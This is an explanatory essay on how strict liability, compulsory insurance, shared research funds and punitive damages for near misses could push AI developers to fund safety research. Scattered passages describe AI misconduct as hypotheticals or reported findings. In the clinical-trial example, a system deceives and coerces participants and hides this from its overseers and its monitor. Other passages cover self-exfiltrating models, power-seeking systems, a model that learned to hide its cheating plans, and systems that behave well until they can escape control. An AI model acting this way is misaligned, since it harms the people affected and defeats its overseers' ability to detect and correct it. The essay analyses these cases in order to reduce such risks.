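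Weil also concedes the public goods problem, and suggests prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment in safety research. In the example, one developer would pay for the rest of the programme if the government contributed slightly more than $70 million. If the developers faced no liability and had no other reason to do the research, the government would have to pay the full $120 million. Liability can therefore make subsidies cheaper, which supports Weil's view that subsidies should supplement liability.

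A prize pays only for success, but somebody has to define success in advance, and a company might pass the test without making its models safer. Arrow points out that payment by results leaves inventors with risks they can't fully insure against. A subsidy for research spending avoids this, but developers may relabel work they would have done anyway.

If the government funds research directly, officials must choose the projects, and Weil's case against regulation rests partly on how little officials know about frontier AI. However, a funder can support many different projects at once, while a regulator writing a single rule can't hedge in this way. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies when nobody can tell which will succeed, then dropping the less promising ones as results come in. Trout would use a matching scheme called quadratic financing, in which the developers'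 own contributions guide where public money goes.

### Which research spills over

Suppose a project saves its developer $50 million, and each of three rivals gains a fraction α of that amount. The project is then worth $50 million × (1 + 3α) to the four companies together, but the developer will pay at most $50 million for it. That is also the right limit for society if α is 0. If α is 1, the developer turns down every project costing between $50 million and $200 million, although all of them would be worth funding.

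Published interpretability methods are near the top of this range. In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source tools for circuit tracing, which follows the internal steps a model takes to produce an answer. Anyone can use these tools on a model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are public. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so outside academics can't trace circuits in them. A rival developer can freely adapt the method to its own models.

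Some findings about training spread even more easily, because rivals only need to be told what to avoid. After OpenAI reported that penalising a model for writing out plans to cheat can teach it to hide those plans, every other developer could avoid the mistake for free. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution it uses to train Claude, with a licence that lets anyone copy the text. A rival would still have to work out how to train a model on such a document.

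Rivals benefit less fully from each other's evaluation suites. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations and a third scores the results. Rivals can use it immediately. But a fixed set of questions becomes less useful if the answers end up in a model's training data, and publishing some questions would be dangerous. One of the biological tests that OpenAI reported using in February 2025 was an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI did describe the test it later built from the Hugging Face incident. Rivals could copy the idea but would have to adapt it to their own security systems.

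Rivals benefit least from fixes tied to one model. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed its training tasks to remove those that rewarded cheating, and the repaired tasks mainly helped models trained on them. Rivals could learn that such a check was worthwhile, but they still had to check their own tasks. A filter tuned to one model's mistakes likewise mainly helps that model.

Liability could therefore favour narrow fixes over general methods. Suppose one of four developers has one team and must choose between two projects that cost the same. One would fix a flaw in its own model and save it $50 million. The other would produce a general method that saved each of the four developers $45 million, or $180 million in total. The developer chooses the fix, and society loses $130 million. The general method might also have been more useful for future models.

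Developers already publish a lot of research that helps their rivals, so something other than savings on damages must motivate them. Publishing attracts researchers who want their work to be read, and it improves a company's reputation. A developer may also want its rivals to be safer, because an accident at one company can bring regulation on all of them. Arrow likewise stressed motives other than money, though he was writing mainly about universities, governments and private donors. These motives might still lead developers to publish under strict liability, but their current openness is weak evidence of that, because sharing research would then put them at a greater disadvantage by reducing the damages their rivals pay.

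### Joint funds and shared tests

Arrow suggested a larger role for research institutes funded by industry, government and philanthropy. AI developers have contributed to two funds that combine money from such sources, though both give grants to outside researchers instead of running their own laboratories.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave. Even if the four companies had supplied $10 million between them, they would have given an average of $2.5 million each, compared with the $30 million each would owe for the programme in the example.

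The fund has supported independent research in two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reports that the Forum chose the latest projects from more than 100 proposals. The fund was still just "over $10 million", as at the start, and the Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. A shortage of good proposals doesn't seem to be keeping the fund small.

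The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a larger fund, the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and others then joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million, according to GovCon Exec), about a fifth of the total. At that exchange rate the whole fund is about $36 million, less than a third of the $120 million programme.

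The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 projects. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible. Another supports economists applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Arrow expected companies to neglect broad research of this kind.

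The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, said a second funding round was due to open. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Alignment research often takes several years, so researchers need reliable funding for longer than one round.

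Neither fund is a fair test of Trout's argument, because the companies contributed without a $50 million incentive from a strict liability rule. The funds do show that competing developers can pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose the projects, but that companies have so far given only modest sums out of goodwill or concern for their reputations. The companies may have gained influence or good publicity from their contributions, as well as research.

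Developers can also exchange tests without pooling money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own alignment and safety tests on each other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse. An exchange reduces free-riding because each company learns about its own models in return for testing the other's, and can stop if the other stops. But plaintiffs could use a rival's report that a model is unsafe, so the threat of lawsuits might make companies less willing to publish the results.

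The Frontier Model Forum also announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and in February 2026 it announced an update on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. This sharing can stop several companies from suffering the same attack, but it spreads knowledge that companies already have and doesn't by itself pay anyone to produce more.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law doesn't prohibit a joint research fund. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 they must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the venture can generally recover actual damages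 instead of triple damages. The Act doesn't protect companies that use the venture to exchange price, cost or sales information that the research doesn't require.

The four developers could therefore probably fund the $120 million programme together, especially if they published the results. They would have less official guidance than before December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In the European Union, a joint research agreement between competitors qualifies for an automatic exemption only if their combined market share is 25% or less. A venture among the largest developers might exceed that limit and would then need its own legal assessment.

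An agreement to delay releases until the research was finished would be much riskier, because courts could treat it as an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. A safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Weil suggests that antitrust exemptions may be justified to slow a race between developers. A joint pause would probably need such an exemption, but an ordinary research fund would not.

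Companies can also use joint research to avoid progress. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for allegedly using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology. The companies had agreed to share patents without charge, so none of them could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers might be similarly tempted to hold back under negligence, because a proven technique can raise the standard of care for all of them. They might be less tempted under strict liability. Strict liability would not have helped much with smog, though, because no victim could have traced it to a particular carmaker.

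## Harms larger than a developer can pay, and mandatory insurance

Even a developer that was liable for every harm it caused, and shared its research costs with its rivals, would ignore part of the largest harms, because no company can lose more than it has. If a court ordered a developer with $100 billion to pay $5 trillion, the developer would pay the $100 billion and go bankrupt, and its victims would bear the rest.

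Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant who can't pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 as a $30,000 loss. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on running it safely.

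In the developer's sum, the size of the harm, L, therefore gives way to the smaller of L and A, where A is everything the developer has to lose:

x + r + p(x, r) × min(L, A)

A large developer could pay for the $5 billion harm in the running example. But suppose a system has a 0.01% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm over its lifetime, and a $20 million research programme would halve that chance. The programme would reduce expected harm by 0.005% of $5 trillion, or $250 million. A developer with $100 billion to lose would count only 0.005% of $100 billion, or $5 million, and turn the programme down. One with $1 trillion to lose would count $50 million and fund it. Only a developer with more than $400 billion to lose would gain by funding the programme.

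The poorer developer would also release systems that it should hold back. This system's expected harm is $500 million, but the developer counts only $10 million of it, so it would release the system for a profit of $11 million.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because due care then removes liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose a court would certainly have expected the $20 million programme. A developer with $300 billion to lose would fund it under negligence, because doing so would save the full $30 million in expected damages. Under strict liability the programme would save only $15 million, so the developer would refuse. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that strict liability does better when care costs money instead of effort. Research costs money in this example and negligence still does better, so that result may not carry over to a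 harm this rare. The example counts against Weil's case for strict liability, though it assumes that the court knows which research to require.

### Research on likelihood and research on severity

Research can make a disaster less likely or limit the damage if one happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A better training method might stop the model from escaping. Research on finding and shutting down escaped copies would reduce the harm but not the chance of escape.

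The table compares the first programme with one that leaves the chance at 0.01% but cuts the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion.

| | Value of halving the chance | Value of cutting the harm to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $250 million | $400 million |
| Developer with $100 billion to lose | $5 million | Nothing |
| Developer with $1 trillion to lose | $50 million | Nothing |

Neither developer gains from the second programme, because an award of $1 trillion would still take everything either one has. The poorer developer would gain only if research brought the harm below $100 billion. If research cut the harm to $50 billion, it would prevent $495 million of expected harm but save that developer only $5 million.

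Strict liability therefore favours research that makes the largest harms less likely over research that makes them less severe. Much alignment research is of the first kind anyway. But if Weil is right that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system safe, research on limiting the damage may be the better investment, and a judgment-proof developer has the least reason to fund it.

The risk of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction, slightly lowering the cost of safety to a firm because the firm pays partly with money that its victims would otherwise collect. Trout credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that it matters little for rare harms. In the example, the developer would have lost the $20 million anyway in 0.01% of cases, which lowers the programme's expected cost by $2,000.

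### What the developers had to lose in 2026

Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that private insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay it, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but that many start-ups could not. OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, were harder to judge, because their investors might have either provided the money or rushed to withdraw.

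Both companies are much larger now. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* cited a source who put the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Either company could probably survive a $20 billion bill now. For harms of that size, Trout's conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem therefore looks safer than when he wrote it, but the companies' growth doesn't show whether it holds for a harm 250 times larger.

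A valuation also overstates what victims could collect. It reflects the profits investors expect, which would fall sharply after a catastrophe. A court can seize a company's cash, chips and buildings, but lenders who hold these as security are paid first. Victims may receive shares in a reorganised company, but those shares will be worth only as much as the remaining business. A laboratory valued at $1 trillion might well have less than $100 billion to pay its victims.

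A laboratory with a large parent company has more money behind it. Alphabet planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, so it could probably pay $100 billion if it had to. But shareholders, including parent companies, are not normally liable for a company's debts, so a parent could protect its own assets by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

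American firms seem to have moved hazardous work into small companies as lawsuits over slow-developing diseases became more common. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Training a frontier model is too expensive for a tiny company, but a separate company could run the finished model.

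### What owners would lose without a lawsuit

The calculations so far assume that the developer would lose money only through a court judgment. But a developer that caused a $5 trillion disaster would probably also lose most of its customers, a government might close it down, and its owners might be killed. The owners therefore already have a reason to prevent such a disaster, and liability adds only the threat of losing whatever value the company would otherwise have kept.

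Suppose a developer would lose 80% of its value after the disaster even if nobody sued. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, halving the chance of disaster is worth $40 million to its owners without liability, and strict liability adds $10 million. The developer funds the $20 million programme in either case. If the developer is worth $100 billion, the programme is worth $4 million to its owners without liability and $5 million with it, so the developer does not fund it in either case. Strict liability changes the decision only for a developer worth between $400 billion and $500 billion.

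For the largest harms, a developer's wealth and its own estimate of the danger may matter more than the liability rule. Liability matters more for harms of a few billion dollars, which a company could cause and still stay in business.

The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) in which a firm can fail because an accident bankrupts it or because its business does badly. The firm may take more care than is socially best if accidents are the main threat. But if it is more likely to fail commercially, it takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take, because spending on safety makes commercial failure more likely. Trout thinks most AI start-ups are in this second group, since they fear falling behind competitors more than a rare disaster. This described OpenAI and Anthropic better in 2025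 than it does now, but both still spend heavily to keep up.

### Turning a remote loss into a premium

A legislature could require developers to insure against harm they cannot pay for. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows how this can restore some of the missing incentive to take precautions. For example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. A precaution that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save him $100 in expected liability without insurance, but with it he saves $500 on his premium, provided the insurer can see that he has taken the precaution.

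Few judgment-proof firms would voluntarily buy insurance for harms larger than their assets, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. For the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example, that part would be 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover. For a developer with $100 billion facing a $5 trillion harm, it would be 98%.

A premium also makes the developer pay before an accident happens. Trout cites research on dangerous industries finding that managers tend to stay in a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they have little reason to worry about a very rare accident. They can't ignore an annual bill. If the premium just covered expected claims, $200 billion of cover against the $5 trillion harm would cost $20 million over the system's lifetime, or $5 million a year if the developer used the system for four years.

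The research programme would halve that premium, but the $10 million saved is less than the programme's $20 million cost. A developer with $100 billion of its own to pay claims beyond the insurance cover would save another $5 million in expected losses, and would still not fund the programme. It would do so if the results also applied to its next model and the insurer reduced that model's premium by the same amount.

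Shavell's favourable result depends on the insurer being able to observe how careful the policyholder is. If it can't, insurance weakens the policyholder's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accidents. In his 1986 article, Shavell noted that insurers can easily check that a company has installed a safety device but have more trouble judging how well it trains its staff. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer had sealed its test environments or switched on a monitor. It could count the members of an interpretability team, but it would struggle to tell whether their work had made the model safer. Premium discounts might therefore go mainly to containment, which developers already find easier to buy than research.

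Legislators could instead require each developer to hold a minimum amount of money. In Shavell's model, this keeps out the firms with the fewest assets but doesn't make the remaining firms more or less careful. In the model, it can also exclude small firms that would have done more good than harm. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He offers only intuition as evidence, but a required reserve would not correct a chief executive who thinks the danger is negligible.

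### Developers that underrate their own risk

In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the idea to AI, as van der Merwe and colleagues did earlier. The developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they see the least reason to slow down.

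An insurer that makes its own estimate of the risk can partly correct for a developer that underestimates it. If the true chance of the $5 trillion harm is 0.01% but the leading developer believes it is 0.001%, the developer thinks halving the risk on $200 billion of liability is worth $1 million. An insurer that believes the true figure would take $10 million off the premium for the same reduction. For a large harm that the developer has dismissed, this correction may matter more than the extra money insurance provides.

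Insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too, since the one that most underestimates the risk offers the lowest price and wins the customer. Trout argues that established insurers have learned to charge more when they are uncertain, and that regulators test whether insurers could survive very bad years. He would let only insurers with a high rating for financial strength satisfy the requirement, because he expects that weak ones might otherwise compete by charging too little.

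Insurers could charge a lot for uncertainty. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes, and to refuse to offer much more than $500 million. If an insurer did sell $2 billion of cover at 6%, the developer would pay $120 million a year. If $20 million of research then led the insurer to cut its price by a sixth, the developer would recover that money in the first year. The premium would therefore encourage research far more than one based on expected claims alone, but only research whose results an outsider could understand and trust.

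### A cap of $200 billion

Trout's 2024 paper recommends strict liability for AI catastrophes up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. He argues that firms can't pay unlimited damages anyway, so a cap well above what they own, backed by insurance, would improve matters. He suggests, without offering data, that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less with AI without making them more careful.

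In the example, raising the amount at stake still makes a difference well beyond $200 billion, because the programme becomes worth funding at $400 billion. Trout could still be right if developers had already funded every useful project by the time $200 billion was at stake, or if they couldn't find more researchers. A developer in that position could reduce the danger further only by building or releasing less, which some people would welcome.

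The companies' growth has also weakened his case for the cap. In 2024, a cap of $200 billion was more than any stand-alone AI developer was worth. For a developer with $1 trillion at stake, the programme would reduce expected damages by $50 million if liability had no limit, but would reduce premiums by only $10 million under the cap. The cap would lead the developer to stop funding the research unless it had other reasons to continue.

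### Evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks

The best evidence that compulsory cover changes firms' behaviour comes from research on pollution. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas, where a small firm could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug its abandoned wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require nearly all producers to post a bond, a guarantee usually provided by an outside company. The standard amounts ranged from $25,000 for a firm with up to ten wells to $250,000 for a firm with 100 or more.

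Boomhower used state records to compare firms before and after the rule applied to them. Roughly one producer in twenty left the industry immediately, and most of these were small firms with poor environmental records. The small firms that remained caused less environmental damage and produced less oil. Large producers, which already had substantial assets at risk, changed little.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites to study leaks from underground fuel tanks. After one state closed a public fund that had paid for clean-ups, tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20% as owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. The public fund had already covered the cost of the damage, so the improvement came from how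 insurers set their prices.

Other studies Trout reviews are less favourable. One found that Chinese firms with insurance against frequent, minor pollution became less careful, and another found strong evidence that car insurance has a similar effect on drivers. But American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm most reliably when the possible losses are large and rare and the victims are not the firm's customers, and an AI catastrophe fits that description.

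The analogy with alignment research is weaker. A tank owner could buy a better tank, and a Texas producer knew how to plug a well. These studies show that firms with little to lose use known precautions more when somebody makes them pay, but not that firms try to invent new ones. The guarantees also roughly matched ordinary clean-up costs, whereas no private insurer could come close to covering $5 trillion.

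### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because a few companies run complicated plants that could do enormous damage and have had few accidents to learn from. When the American industry began, no insurer would cover it. The government required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and promised to cover some of the losses beyond what insurers would pay.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on some of the third-party liability insurance that nuclear plants must carry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to the results. Insurers with little accident data have to study how accidents might happen, and the monopoly prevents competitors from profiting from what the pool learns.

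The pool did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards the operators realised that an accident at one plant could ruin all of them, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A company must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and the institute's inspections influence the company's premium. When one operator ignored repeated warnings, the institute shared them with the operator's board and the federal regulator, and the operator's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

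Trout regards this as unusually successful self-regulation, and other scholars agree. It is less clear how much of the success is due to insurance, because Three Mile Island also led to stricter federal regulation, and Trout considers the threat of more regulation crucial to the institute's success. The timing suggests that liability alone had not been enough. Since 1975 every operator had been obliged to contribute if another plant had a major accident, but the operators created the institute only after one had happened.

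The nuclear bodies mainly inspect plants and spread good practice, and the institute does some research. They could do this because engineers largely agreed on what made a plant safer. An inspector could check a frontier developer's access controls and test records, but no expert could yet tell the developer how to make sure its next model had no dangerous aims.

### Whether insurers would pay for the research

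Insurers sometimes fund research. American car insurers jointly support an institute that crash-tests vehicles, publishes safety ratings and develops safer technology. Insurers began crash-testing long before the federal road safety agency did, and they also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout admits that such cooperation is unusual, because an insurer that makes its customers safer may lose them to a competitor that hasn't paid for the work.

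A single insurer for all the frontier developers would not have that problem. The next table shows how much the $20 million programme would reduce expected claims if there were four developers, each with the 0.01% chance of a $5 trillion harm and each able to use the programme's results.

| Cover for each developer | Reduction for one developer | Reduction for an insurer of all four |
|---|---|---|
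| $2 billion | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $20 billion | $1 million | $4 million |
| $200 billion | $10 million | $40 million |

If each developer carried $200 billion of cover, the insurer would fund a research programme that no single developer would fund to lower its own premium. Insurance could therefore also solve much of the public goods problem. If each carried $20 billion, the insurer would refuse unless the research also prevented other claims.

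Trout's own proposal is at the small end of this range. He wants a law requiring only a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The law would bar captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent. Otherwise, Alphabet or Microsoft could satisfy the law by insuring itself, and no outsider would examine its risks. He hopes that developers would form a mutual insurer under the threat that the government would otherwise make insurance companies create a pool. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

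If the mutual's cover were capped at $2 billion, expected claims from the $5 trillion harm would give it almost no reason to pay for the programme. The smaller catastrophes it also covered would give it more reason. For example, if each of the four developers had a 1% chance of causing at least $2 billion in harm, expected claims would be $20 million per developer. Research that halved this chance for all four would save the mutual $40 million in expected claims, and might also prevent a few much larger disasters if they had the same causes. The developers might also use the mutual to protect the industry's reputation, as nuclear operators did, and to cooperate on safety with less risk of breaking antitrust law.

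Trout expects an insurer to support testing for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling AI agents that nobody fully trusts, and possibly interpretability research. He does not expect it to fund entirely new approaches to building AI that are irrelevant to its customers' existing products. An insurer would therefore be likely to fund evaluation but unlikely to fund the fundamental design changes that Weil hopes liability would encourage.

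Strict liability would give insurers more reason to prevent harm. Under negligence, a monopoly insurer might be as wary as developers of any discovery that could raise the standard of care. Insurers can also reduce claims by helping customers win lawsuits, and Trout cites studies of cyber insurance in which lawyers kept damaging findings about security failures hidden. Under strict liability, customers would have fewer ways to win in court, so preventing harm would be a better use of insurers' money.

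### What insurers cover now

No insurer yet plays this role. Trout reports that, by late 2025, brokers expected companies' existing policies to cover most AI losses so far, such as those from invented facts and copyright claims. Few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could still dispute the claims. More insurers were adding AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, was preparing to release generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability cover.

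At the same time, Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups were selling insurance designed for AI. This market was growing at the start of 2026, but its products covered small and medium-sized losses, mostly to customers, and insurers offered almost no cover for catastrophes. Ordinary policies have low limits for a single claim and almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include some of the worst things an AI system might cause.

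Even if a law required AI developers to buy catastrophe cover, insurers would not have enough money to pay the claims. Trout estimates that US property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and every other risk they cover. If they committed all of it to one AI developer, it would still cover less than a quarter of a $5 trillion harm. For harm beyond what insurance can cover, Weil proposes damages for near misses, and Trout proposes fees that the government would charge in advance.

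## Punitive damages and risk fees for uninsurable catastrophes

Nobody can collect $5 trillion from a developer after a catastrophe, so any charge for that risk has to come earlier. Weil proposes charging for it through punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms that could have been much worse. Trout proposes that the government collect a fee before the developer trains the model.

### Charging for a near miss

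Weil's main example is a clinical trial run by an AI system. The drug is risky and the system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. Participants fall seriously ill and sue. The system has acted against its owners' wishes, but on a small scale, perhaps because it had narrow goals or a short time horizon. Weil argues that the people who deployed it probably couldn't have been confident that it would fail so mildly. He would make them pay damages for the illnesses and for having risked a catastrophe.

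He supposes that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe causing an average of $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, developed the general proposal. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out the formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

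S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm from the system. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

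In the clinical trial everyone was injured in the same way, so EP/EA is 1, and each participant gets a hundredth of the $2 billion. Suppose the system also did $10 million of harm by miscalculating doses, and that EP is 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the overdosed ones, for an average of 0.6. The deceived participants would share about $1.67 billion and the overdosed ones about $330 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the people whose injuries are most closely tied to the larger danger.

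If a developer were certain to be sued over a near miss, Weil's rule would restore the incentive that bankruptcy removes. In the earlier example, a system had a 0.01% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. A developer with $100 billion to lose valued halving that chance at only $5 million, so it rejected the $20 million research programme. Under Weil's rule, it would expect to pay $500 million in punitive damages. The programme would halve that, saving the developer $250 million, which is also the programme's value to society.

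Courts would need a threshold between harms they can compensate and harms that count towards N. Weil's article used $1 trillion, but he said on AXRP that he understood insurance policies to top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by proving that it could insure more.

### When near misses are rare

A developer discounts a possible damages award by the chance that it will never have to pay. If a system like the one in the clinical trial led to a lawsuit only one time in ten, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average. The award would have to be $20 billion to deter the developer as much as a $2 billion award it was certain to pay.

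Whether Weil's formula produces the larger figure depends on how a jury reads CT. He defines CT as the total expected compensable harm. With a 10% chance of $10 million in harm, CT is $1 million, so each participant's share becomes a tenth of N, or $200 million, and the whole award is $20 billion. But he also writes that estimating CT only requires working out how much compensable harm the system actually did. On that reading, CT is $10 million and the award stays at $2 billion. A statute would have to specify the first reading, or the rule would underdeter whenever a lawsuit was uncertain.

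A developer may again be unable to pay the larger award. This table shows what a developer with $100 billion to lose would expect to pay in punitive damages for the clinical trial system.

| Chance that a near miss reaches court | Near misses in court per catastrophe | Award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | 50 | $20 billion | $2 billion |
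| 1% | 5 | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | $2 trillion | $100 million |

More generally, let p be the chance of the catastrophe, H its size, q the chance that a near miss reaches court and A the amount the developer has to lose. The award has to be pH/q, and the developer can pay it only if H is no larger than A × q/p. Weil describes the same limit in words, saying that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm. He concedes that if there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers reduce the most extreme risks.

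On AXRP, Weil added that the rule might work without a near miss happening, because developers that expected to pay would try hard to avoid one. He is right, but they must still expect a near miss to be much more likely than the catastrophe. Trout objects that injuries correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil answers that even if one system gives no warning, a very similar one might, so developers would still have a reason to be careful. He also expects some systems to try to seize power and fail, defrauding people to gather resources before somebody shuts them down. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 suggest that misbehaviour short of catastrophe isn't rare, at least in systems with some safeguards switched off.

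None of this helps with a system that behaves well until it can escape human control. Weil himself describes a system aware enough of its situation to serve its users faithfully while waiting for that chance. Its developer might never face a near-miss lawsuit, however large the risk. If there were strong reasons to think warnings unlikely, Weil would consider a backstop requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do from the US Food and Drug Administration. That would be a significant concession, since he rests much of his case for liability on how little regulators know.

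### Which research the rule would fund

Ordinary damages can lead researchers to focus on preventing everyday harms, because those are the harms that reach court. Weil's formula corrects for much of this. If the developer of the clinical trial system fixed the dosing errors, it would save $10 million in compensatory damages but still owe the remaining plaintiffs $2 billion in punitive damages. Research that halved the catastrophic risk would save the developer $1 billion in punitive damages, even if it prevented no ordinary injuries.

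The exception is research that eliminates the near misses. Without an injured plaintiff there is no lawsuit, so the $2 billion disappears even if the catastrophic risk remains. Weil said on AXRP that he worries about this. In his Lawfare article, he listed it as a possible failure but saw no strong reason to expect it.

If the jury applies his formula literally, weighting by EP ensures that a developer gains nothing by removing only the most revealing cases. Suppose the developer stops the deception but leaves the danger behind it, so that only the dosing errors injure anyone. The overdosed patients are then the only plaintiffs, and their EP is the average, so EP/EA is 1 and they receive the full $2 billion. But a jury might well refuse to award $2 billion for an arithmetic mistake. If it weighted the award by EP alone, it would award $400 million, and the developer would have saved $1.6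 billion by making the warning signs less obvious.

Suppose a system is certain to cause a near miss that would cost its developer $2 billion in punitive damages, and the developer can choose between two $20 million projects. One halves the chance of catastrophe and saves $1 billion in damages. The other trains the system never to misbehave where anyone might notice, which saves the full $2 billion but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The second project is more profitable, and the developer could end up pursuing it without intending to hide anything, just by favouring training methods that make incidents stop. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model cheated without writing them down, which shows how this might happen.

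The weighting can't fix this, because it only divides the punitive damages among people who sue. A developer would need some other reason to find out whether its system had lost its tendency to deceive or was just no longer getting caught. Interpretability researchers hope to determine this, but Weil's rule would give developers a financial reason to fund that work only if juries accepted the result when estimating N.

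### Putting a number on the risk

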